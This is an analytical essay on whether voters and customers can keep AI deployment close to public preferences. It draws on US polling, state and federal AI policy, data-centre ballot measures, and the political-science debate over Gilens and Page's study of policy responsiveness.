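# Will Democratic and Market Pressure Keep AI Deployment in Line with Public Preferences?

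## The claim and the terms it rests on

People in a market democracy can influence a new technology by voting for politicians who will regulate it and by declining to buy it. Many people expect both to work on artificial intelligence. They argue that if companies and governments deploy AI in ways people dislike, voters will punish the politicians who allowed it and customers will punish the companies that sold it, so AI deployment will stay near what the public wants. AI deployment here means the release and use of AI systems in products, workplaces and government, along with the data centres that run them.

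McGuire makes a confident recent statement of the political half of the claim in *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, and expects public pressure to make near-zero federal regulation unsustainable as job losses and other disruptions affect voters personally. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) bases a similar forecast on history, arguing that demands for government intervention grow when new technologies alarm the public. Such demands still have to be turned into rules, which is a good part of the difficulty. In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Commenting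 on the survey, the political scientist Matt Levendusky sees "real potential rewards to either party" that wins the public's trust on the subject.

The market half of the claim is older and usually comes from people who want less regulation. When a US government agency asked in 2023 how to make AI companies accountable, the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, replied in a Fox News opinion piece that customers in a competitive market already hold companies accountable, and do so before anyone else. It made exceptions for products that affect third parties and for cases where buyers know much less than sellers. In a 2025 podcast from the science magazine Undark, the writer Greg Beato made the milder argument that users should mostly decide what is useful to them, and that regulators should respond to real risks, which often become clear only after some deployment.

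Different camps tend to make the claim about democratic pressure and the claim about market pressure. The combined claim is stronger than either camp's alone, because customers might succeed where voters fail, or the other way round.

### Nine premises

The political half needs four things to be true.

1. **The public has definite preferences about AI.** A public preference is what people say they want when asked, or choose when they vote on a single question.
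2. **Politicians perceive those preferences.** A legislator who misreads the district can betray it with the best intentions.
3. **Politicians act on them even when organised interests object.** Organised interests are companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that act together to influence policy.
4. **The resulting rules survive vetoes and reach deployment.** A law that a governor vetoes, a court strikes down or nobody enforces changes nothing about the product.

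The market half needs four more.

5. **Buyers want what the public wants.** The people who pay for AI may be employers or enthusiasts, with tastes unlike the majority's.
6. **Buyers can see what they are buying.** Nobody can refuse a feature they do not know is there.
7. **Buyers can switch.** They need an acceptable alternative, and leaving must not cost too much.
8. **Companies need their money.** A threat to stop paying is empty if the company lives on investors or on a few large contracts.

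The last premise applies to both halves.

9. **Both kinds of pressure last.** Voters and customers must keep their leverage as AI spreads.

Public opinion can influence AI deployment by two routes. The first works only if premises 1 to 4 all hold, and the second only if premises 5 to 8 all hold, but either can work when the other fails. A resident who cannot avoid a data centre by shopping elsewhere can still vote on it, and a user whose legislature never discusses chatbots can still cancel a subscription.

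As an invented example, suppose that on a given issue each premise has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. All four political premises then hold together with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that at least one of the two chains holds is about 65%, and adding premise 9 lowers it to 52%. Real premises are not independent. A company rich enough to outspend its opponents in politics may also be rich enough to lose some customers, which would weaken both chains at once. The answer will also differ by issue, since voters may have considerable control over where data centres go and almost none over how a laboratory trains its next model.

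The phrase "voters will punish politicians" also does not specify which of two theories of elections it relies on. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compares them. In accountability theories, legislators serve their constituents because they fear losing their seats. But voters may still reelect an incumbent who got AI wrong if the challenger looks worse. In selection theories, voters choose people who already think as they do, and those people then follow their own convictions. Selection hardly depends on premise 2, because a like-minded legislator does not have to study the polls.

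Selection is harder on a new issue like AI, however, because voters can't pick candidates who share their views unless they know where the candidates stand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that many Americans do not yet see AI policy as a clear difference between the parties. Voters can therefore infer less from a candidate's party about their position on AI than about their position on, say, immigration.

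### Responsiveness and congruence

Political scientists have two main measures of how well policy fits opinion. *Responsiveness* is how much policy changes when opinion changes, or how much more likely a policy is to pass when support for it is higher. For example, policy is responsive if a legislature rejects a law requiring labels on AI-generated images, then passes it after public support grows. *Congruence* is whether a policy in force matches what the majority wants. If 55% of a state's residents want facial recognition banned in schools and state law bans it, the policy is congruent, whatever the legislators' reasons.

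The economist John Matsusaka gives both a simple mathematical form in Matsusaka (2025), in *Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*. Congruence for a yes-or-no vote equals 1 if the legislator voted as most constituents would have, and 0 if not. Responsiveness is a slope. Researchers fit a line

Y = α + βS + e

where Y is the legislator's vote (1 for yes, 0 for no), S is the share of constituents in favour, and e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope β gives the responsiveness. The intercept α captures how easy or hard it is to get a yes at any level of support.

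The same line also applies to whole bills, and a made-up case shows how the two measures can differ. A state is considering a bill that would require employers to tell job applicants when an AI system has screened them out. With 60% of residents in favour, the bill has a 20% chance of passing. After a scandal, support rises to 70% and the chance of passing rises to 30%. Both rise by ten percentage points, so β is 1, which is highly responsive. The bill is still likely to fail, and it does, even though 70% of residents want it.

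Now suppose this state considers 100 bills, each with 70% support. A bill's chance of passing equals its support minus 40 points, so 30 pass and 70 fail, and policy is congruent in only 30 cases. The cause is a low α. Anything that makes all legislation harder to pass, such as a crowded calendar, a hostile committee chair, or a governor who vetoes often, lowers α without changing β. Someone who measured only the slope, β, would conclude that the democracy was healthy, because a bill's chance of passing still rises point for point with its support.

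Responding to a change in opinion can also leave policy out of line with what citizens want. In Matsusaka's example, the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but opinion then shifts and they want $11. If the government responds by raising the wage to $12, it is still $1 too high, whereas an unresponsive government that left it at $11 would now match citizens' preferences. Across 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 state laws, Matsusaka found responsiveness an unreliable guide to congruence.

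The optimistic claim about AI is that deployment will stay *near* what the public wants, which is a claim about congruence. A weaker claim is that public pressure pushes deployment in the direction the public favours. The weaker claim could be true even if deployment stayed far from majority opinion for years, so evidence for it does not establish the stronger one.

### Salience, consumer sovereignty, exit and voice

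*Salience* is how much an issue weighs with voters compared with other issues. AI has low salience for a voter who wants strict AI rules but chooses a candidate based on grocery prices. McGuire is confident about 2028 but concedes that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the problems Americans consider most important. Salience matters because voters must accept or reject all of a candidate's positions together, and positions on low-salience issues have little effect on that choice. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of American state policy, cites the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips as showing that policy often departs from what the majority wants on specific issues, but is more likely to match on salient ones.

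*Consumer sovereignty* is the idea that buyers' choices determine what is produced and on what terms. On this view, if enough people refuse to buy phones with an assistant that is always listening, manufacturers will stop making them. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, traces the term to a 1936 book by the economist William Harold Hutt. Hutt cared less about efficiency than about power, and asked why consumers should have so much say over what an economy produces. The term suits the market half of the claim about AI, which is also about who gets to decide.

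In Albert Hirschman's terms, people can respond to decline through *exit* (leaving) or *voice* (complaining in order to change things). When a chatbot starts to fill its answers with advertisements, one subscriber might cancel (exit) while another writes an angry review or petitions the company (voice). Voting is a form of voice, and the market half of the claim relies mostly on exit. Exit can weaken voice, because if the most demanding customers leave first, the company receives fewer complaints from those who stay.

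The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* notes that the term has both a descriptive and a normative use. Some economists say that consumers do rule, and others say that they should. Arguments about representation have the same split. People who see legislators as delegates want them to vote as most of their constituents would, while those who see them as trustees want them to use their own judgement and may be relieved when a legislature does not act on a public panic about AI.

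The nine premises address only the factual question of whether AI deployment will follow public preferences. Whether it should is a moral question, and a difficult one, because majorities can be badly informed or indifferent to a minority's interests. Someone who thinks the public is wrong about AI could accept every finding that public control is weak and be glad of it.

### American institutions in outline

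Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where power over AI is divided. Congress makes federal law, usually with the president's signature. Each of the 50 states has its own legislature and governor and can pass its own laws on matters such as consumer protection, employment and land use. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, by the count McGuire cites. Every bill has to pass several veto points, stages at which one actor can stop a policy that others support. In Maine, for example, the legislature passed a moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

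Even if a state bill gets past the governor and becomes law, a federal law on the same subject may override it, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. This is called *preemption*. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when Congress's intention to displace state law follows from the federal law's structure and purpose.

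A president cannot simply declare state laws void. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, but it did not itself invalidate any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Trump used the order to direct federal agencies to create a Justice Department task force to sue states, issue new guidance on existing statutes, and attach conditions to federal money. Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

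Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, none of the main federal attempts at preemption was a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants the federal rules to act as a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. The wording matters a great deal for premise 4, because if the rules were a ceiling instead, no majority of a state's voters, however large, could get more protection than Congress offers.

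Money enters American elections partly through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A technology investor can therefore pay for advertisements against a legislator who sponsored an AI bill without giving any money to the legislator's opponent. Large spending does not guarantee results. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, Landymore (2026) judged in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that AI money was not buying the political capital its donors had hoped for. Still, premise 3 has to hold despite both this spending and lobbying, and *The influence of elites, interest groups and average voters on American politics*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises the best-known evidence that it often does not.

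Finally, many Americans can vote on policies as well as politicians. In a *ballot measure*, voters decide a single question directly, often because residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that a residents' group had put on the ballot. The measure asked whether voters should have to approve large tax-financing districts, which cities use to pay for development, including data centres, but it did not ban data centres themselves.

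By November the idea had spread. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data-centre construction, and a report that only one town voted in favour of the centres. Votes like these bypass premises 2 and 3, because they don't require a politician to know what the public wants or to defy a donor. They also let a resident oppose a data centre without giving up a preferred candidate. But although a town can decide what gets built on its land, it has no comparable vote on what the models running in a data centre do.

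## What the public wants from AI and how firmly it wants it

Ballot measures on AI are still rare and mostly concern data centres, so the case for premise 1, that the public has definite preferences, depends mainly on surveys.

American surveys consistently find that most people think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% chose the only other option, "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Other pollsters get similar results with different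 answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% for "too quickly" and 2% for "too slowly" in a February survey that also offered "not sure". In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast.

Answers about regulation are just as lopsided. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited earlier, which ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026, asked 1,330 adults how much the government had done to regulate AI. Of these, 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". When the centre asked mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% answered "too little" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, in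 which 80% said the priority of regulation should be protecting the public interest and 19% said promoting innovation.

These findings could still be an effect of how pollsters word their questions. To check, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on the website Our World in Data. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, and 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally both. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm and 34% more good. The negative share is nearly the same in both surveys, but the positive share is far smaller in the one with a middle answer. The questions differ in other ways too, but this suggests that much of the optimism about AI is lukewarm.

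Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, even though the technology changed enormously over those three years. Americans are unusual in their concern. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026).

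### An experiment with competing proposals

Most survey questions let people ask for safer AI, more innovation and a lead over China without having to give anything up. A *conjoint experiment* makes them choose between packages instead. The researcher breaks a policy into features, has a computer create two proposals by filling in each feature at random, and asks the respondent to pick one.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of proposals for AI rules. The proposals varied in three ways: whether the aim was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. For example, a respondent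 might have to choose between national rules that a government writes for safety and international rules that companies write for innovation. Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Because chance sets the features, proposals that aim at safety are on average the same in every other respect as proposals that aim at innovation. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason. The main measure is the *marginal mean*:

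MM = E[Y | X = l]

Here Y is 1 if the respondent chose a proposal and 0 if not, and X = l means that feature X took the value l, such as "safety". The marginal mean for safety is therefore the share of safety proposals that respondents chose, averaged over the proposals' other features.

That share was 12 percentage points higher for safety than for innovation. One proposal in each pair has to win, so the two shares must be about 56% and 44%. In roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If p is the chance that safety wins when the aims differ, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p = 0.56, so p is about 0.6.

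People picked safety over innovation about 60% of the time, compared with 80% in the Fox News poll. Part of the difference comes from pooling seven countries, since the preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the others. Part comes from carelessness, since about 39% of respondents failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. The other two features can't explain much of the difference, because they had only about a quarter as much influence on people's choices. Some respondents probably just didn't care much which proposal they got.

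Respondents had much weaker preferences about who should regulate AI and at what level. Those in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred that governments rather than firms make the rules, those in Brazil leaned slightly towards firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, while those in China preferred national ones. Americans had no clear preference, which fits the Fox News poll, where 51% wanted the US to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone.

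The order of the questions is another reason to treat these weaker preferences with caution. The preference for government over firms was about four points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, so moving a question changed the answer by more than the average effect of about three points. The preference for safety did not depend on the order in this way, and it held in all three areas of use. In China and India, however, where it was weakest, it was not statistically significant after Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the samples to match the population.

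Left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same things, but social position made more difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, defined by high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety and a stronger preference for government over firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive. It matters for the selection theory of elections, which holds that voters get their way by choosing people who think as they do. If that is how elections work, voters will get less of what they want when nearly all the candidates come from a class that cares less about safety.

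Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences least well, even among Americans, and that the European Union's fits best. They describe US policy as putting innovation first, leaving much to the market and keeping decisions national. Their finding is rough evidence that US policy matches public preferences poorly. Because they compare only three features with two options each, they can show that Americans would rather have rules that aim at safety, but not how strict those rules should be. Their description also fits federal policy better than state policy, since many states have passed their own AI laws.

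### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

People who have never thought about AI regulation can still answer a survey question about it. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) made this a central problem in the study of public opinion. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people's answers changed between interviews in no particular direction. Converse inferred that many respondents had no opinion and were more or less guessing. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*.

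Random guessing can't explain the 61-point lead for safety in the Fox News poll, though some respondents may have guessed. In March 2026, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. But guessing usually makes a majority look smaller than it is. Suppose a third of the Fox News respondents had no view and split evenly between the two answers. They would have added about 17 points to each side, and the other two-thirds would have split 63 points to 2.

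The Annenberg surveys allow a more direct test, because 1,241 people took part in both. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a correlation of 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. By this measure, opinions about AI's impact were nearly as stable over four months as people's reports of their own behaviour. The correlation for new local data centres was lower, at 0.55, but some people had probably changed their minds, since opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys. The centre did not publish a correlation for its question on regulation.

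John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* explains unstable answers differently. In Zaller's view, most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. They have many half-consistent thoughts, and they build an answer for a pollster from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might worry about their daughter's chatbot and also be grateful for an AI system that caught a tumour. They could sincerely give opposite answers in two surveys if one had just mentioned children and the other hospitals. This is a more serious problem for AI polling than guessing, because a question's wording can push everyone's answers in the same direction.

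Much of Zaller's book is about how people take cues from political leaders, which would make opinion on AI fragile if the parties split over it. Zaller later decided that the book had neglected opinions that politicians do little to shape, such as hatred of taxes, which leaders often don't try to change. Worry about AI may be one of these opinions. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, for fear of losing ground to China, yet most Republicans think it is moving too fast. The share of Republicans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58% between spring and summer. But some heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown, so voters who look to prominent people for guidance get conflicting advice.

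### Wording and sponsors

The majority for caution on AI shrinks to a plurality when a poll mentions a drawback, such as China taking the lead. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with little regulation or regulating so strictly that a country like China might take the lead. Light regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation was for 33%, and 23% were not sure. Support for data centres also falls when they raise energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. These answers are consistent, since a data centre that raises people's bills is a worse deal for them.

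The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wants more public oversight of advanced AI and has a sister advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when respondents had to choose between pairs of policies, they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. This margin is weak evidence of support for any actual bill, because few people would choose the alternative as the poll described it. The standards were to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users.

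In the poll's other pairings, people also preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. But 63% chose a temporary ban when the only alternative was no rules. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. A poll that offers only a ban or no rules will therefore find a majority for a ban, though most of that majority would prefer something milder.

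This makes it hard to interpret the finding of the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, that just under two-thirds of Americans support immediately pausing its development until someone proves it safe. They may want a pause, or they may want proof of safety and see no other way to ask for it.

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both commissioned polls on it. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to make safety plans, and would have allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told voters that the bill would make small startups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question gave no argument for the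 bill. Rosenblatt's memo names no client, but The American Prospect attributes the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce. It also points out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which few small startups could do.

The bill's supporters had polls too. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm, then gave arguments from both sides. Two of the bill's co-sponsors, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and an advocacy group, also paid for polls. The advocacy group's results appear in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

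After critics objected to its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Their question, in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, listed what SB1047 would do and then gave each side's main argument. Opponents feared that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

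| Date (2024) | Who paid for or ran the poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor (The American Prospect) | California voters | 77% support |
| July | AI Policy Institute | California voters | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| August | California Chamber of Commerce, according to The American Prospect | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
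| September | AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |
| September | Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor | Registered voters nationwide | 80% want the governor to sign |

Few of these voters can have known much about the bill before a pollster described it to them, so each poll mostly measured their reaction to that description. The September poll with Ball deserves the most trust, because each author had a reason to catch any slant the other introduced. It found a solid majority in favour, but the lead shrank as voters heard more from the other side. It fell from 37 points on the first question to 26 when the pollsters asked whose arguments people agreed with more, and to 15 when they named prominent supporters and opponents. A well-funded opposition campaign might have reduced it further, although even the Chamber's question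 did not produce a majority against the bill.

### Which preferences a politician could follow

People can have opinions about AI in general, particular uses of it, and the risk of catastrophe from *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Pollsters and politicians often fail to distinguish these opinions, though some are more definite than others.

Public opinion about AI in general is negative and stable, and it amounts to a demand that the government do more. Even frequent users share this view. In the summer, 63% of people who used AI many times a month or nearly every day told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that there was too little regulation. But this gives legislators little guidance, because no bill regulates AI in general and almost any action could satisfy the demand.

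People have more definite views on particular uses of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 11% expected it to be good for children's safety online and 6% for privacy. Differences this large suggest that people are not just expressing a general mood about AI.

They also support specific rules after hearing the case against them. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing in mid-2025, along with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts on both sides had reviewed the material. Afterwards, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, for instance in health care or banking, to pass a government test before release, and 80% wanted labels on publicly distributed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Republicans supported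 both slightly more than Democrats did. The respondents came from panels that anyone can join, and the briefing compared the tests to those for new drugs, which probably raised support for them. Still, support was so high after people heard both sides that a legislator could be fairly confident most constituents would approve of such a law.

People are much less settled on who should make the rules. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and 33% were not sure. Few want Washington to stop the states from acting. In AIPI's June poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them act until Congress does. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 59% of voters opposed a ten-year block on state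 AI rules when Congress was considering one. Most people seem to prefer federal rules to state rules, and state rules to none, but they don't much trust either party to write them. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could do a good job.

Quinnipiac asked in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 86% told AIPI that they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The exact percentages mean little, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to an off switch and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to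 them. But the overall direction is hard to doubt, since pollsters who advocate for a cause and those who don't both find it. A legislator could safely assume that most voters want frontier models to be testable and controllable. A law on frontier models also has to settle how safe a model must be before its release and whether a company that can't show its model is safe should have to stop, and polls would be little help with either question.

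## How far policy follows public opinion

Polls show that large majorities want several rules on AI. Under Premise 3, politicians act on such majorities even when organised interests object. Most AI laws are too new to test this premise, but political scientists have compared thousands of poll questions on other subjects with what governments later did. They disagree about whether ordinary Americans have much influence of their own, but they disagree less that the public usually doesn't get the changes it wants. That second finding matters at least as much for AI.

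### Gilens and Page's 1,779 proposals

The best-known evidence against premise 3 is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Martin Gilens and a team of assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For each of the 1,779 usable proposals, they searched news reports, government data and other records to find out whether the change happened within four years.

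Gilens and Page also needed to know what people with different incomes thought. Surveys sort people into income brackets that vary from one survey to the next, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 50th income percentile (the median) and the 90th. Gilens and Page use the median to represent the average citizen and the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, to represent the economic elite.

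To measure organised interests, they took groups that *Fortune* magazine had listed as powerful, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded where each stood on each proposal. Their index is

A = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

where F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same sum for opponents. If three groups strongly favour a proposal and seven strongly oppose it, A = ln 4 − ln 8, or about −0.69. The logarithms make each extra group count for less than the one before, because an eleventh lobby probably adds less pressure than a second.

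Gilens and Page then fitted a line like Matsusaka's, but with three slopes:

Y = α + β₁M + β₂R + β₃A + e

Y is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. M and R are the log-odds of support at the median and at the 90th percentile, and α and e are as before. Each β estimates how much one group's position matters when the other two stay the same.

| Whose position | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three | Predicted chance of adoption, from low to high support |
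|---|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | About 30% throughout |
| 90th income percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% to 47% |

For the 90th percentile, low support means that one person in five favours the change and high support means that four in five do. For interest groups, low support means that five groups strongly oppose the change and none favour it. In each row of the last column, the other two groups are neutral.

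The average citizen's opinion predicts policy fairly well on its own, but its coefficient falls almost to zero when the regression includes all three groups. In that regression, a proposal has about the same chance of being adopted whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens want it. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". In their account, average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too. Several news outlets reported that the study had shown the United States to be an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not described their findings that way.

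### Two groups that nearly always agree

This result depends on separating two groups whose opinions are very similar. Across the proposals, support at the median and at the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.94.

If a manager's two advisers give the same advice on nine questions out of ten, an observer can learn which adviser matters only from the tenth, and mishearing one answer there could reverse the conclusion. Correlated predictors in a statistical analysis pose the same problem. When two predictors have a correlation of r, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.94, it is nearly three times as large.

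Gilens and Page believed that some of the similarity was an artefact. Both estimates come from the same poll, so an oddly worded question will push both in the same direction. They compared 116 sets of near-identical questions and estimated that such shared errors made up 17% of what the two measures had in common. Removing these errors lowered the correlation to 0.78. Without the correction, an ordinary regression gives coefficients that Gilens and Page call implausible.

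Bashir (2015) tested the method by running the regression on artificial data sets in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41. In more than 20% of them, the estimated coefficient was still close to zero.

Gilens replied that the simulation was at fault. Bashir had converted the outcomes to yes or no in a way that shrank the true coefficient to 0.30 before the test began. Bashir had also discarded about 95% of the data sets, keeping only those in which each group's simple relationship with policy resembled the real one. This selected the cases in which chance had hidden the influence of average citizens. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero. Gilens was also right that correlated predictors make estimates less precise without biasing them, and the reported margins of error were small enough to distinguish 0.03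 from 0.41.

But those margins don't include uncertainty about the correction for shared errors. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), the political scientist Peter Enns finds that the results are highly sensitive to the size of that correction, and thinks it is almost certainly too large. Since nobody knows the true size of the shared errors, the near-zero coefficient is much less certain than it looks.

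Bashir also complained that the regression accounts for only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.074). Gilens and Page had reported this themselves, and suggested that their measures were imperfect or that policymaking was erratic. But R² can be low even when the affluent have real influence. If half of all proposals had an 18% chance of adoption and the other half had a 45% chance, the figures for low and high support among the affluent, someone who knew these chances exactly would still get an R² of only about 0.08, because most individual outcomes would remain hard to predict. It is harder to say that the affluent dominate, particularly when, as Bashir notes, 23% of changes that neither income group favoured happened anyway.

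### When the middle and the rich disagree

A simpler method is to count how often each group gets its way. The median and the affluent were on opposite sides of 185 of the proposals, about 10%, and Bashir found that the median group got the outcome it wanted 47% of the time. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examines the same question with the same data. Christopher Wlezien said in a 2016 debate with Benjamin Page that when the middle and the rich disagree, it is "a coin flip" whether the policy passes (Allen-West, 2016). The poor did worse. Proposals that only the poor favoured passed 18.6% of the time, compared with 23.8% for proposals that no income group favoured.

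This count is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. With 185 cases, the median group's 47% win rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, and probably more because some disputes appear several times. At least nine questions concern NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent. When the two groups disagreed, the median group was also more often the one opposing change, and most proposed changes fail regardless of who supports them. Inertia alone should therefore have given the median group more than half of the wins, so its 47% suggests that the affluent had some advantage.

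In reply to critics, Gilens examined policies that one group strongly favoured and found that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to get the policies they favoured. Enns responded that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. Giving middle-income people the same success rate would have changed about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Page's reply to critics was that multimillionaires and billionaires want quite different things from government than average people do, so a comparison with the affluent misses the people who matter most.

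Enns's own explanation for the close result is *coincidental representation*, in which a group gets the policies it wants because policymakers are following someone else who wants the same things. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) argues that this can happen even when one group supports a policy much more than the other. Suppose 75% of middle-income people and 60% of the rich want labels on AI-generated images, while 55% of middle-income people and 40% of the rich want a tax on data centres. Middle-income support is 15 points higher for both policies, but both groups favour labels over the tax. A legislature that listened only to the rich would therefore be more likely to pass the labels than the tax, and so would one that listened only to the middle.

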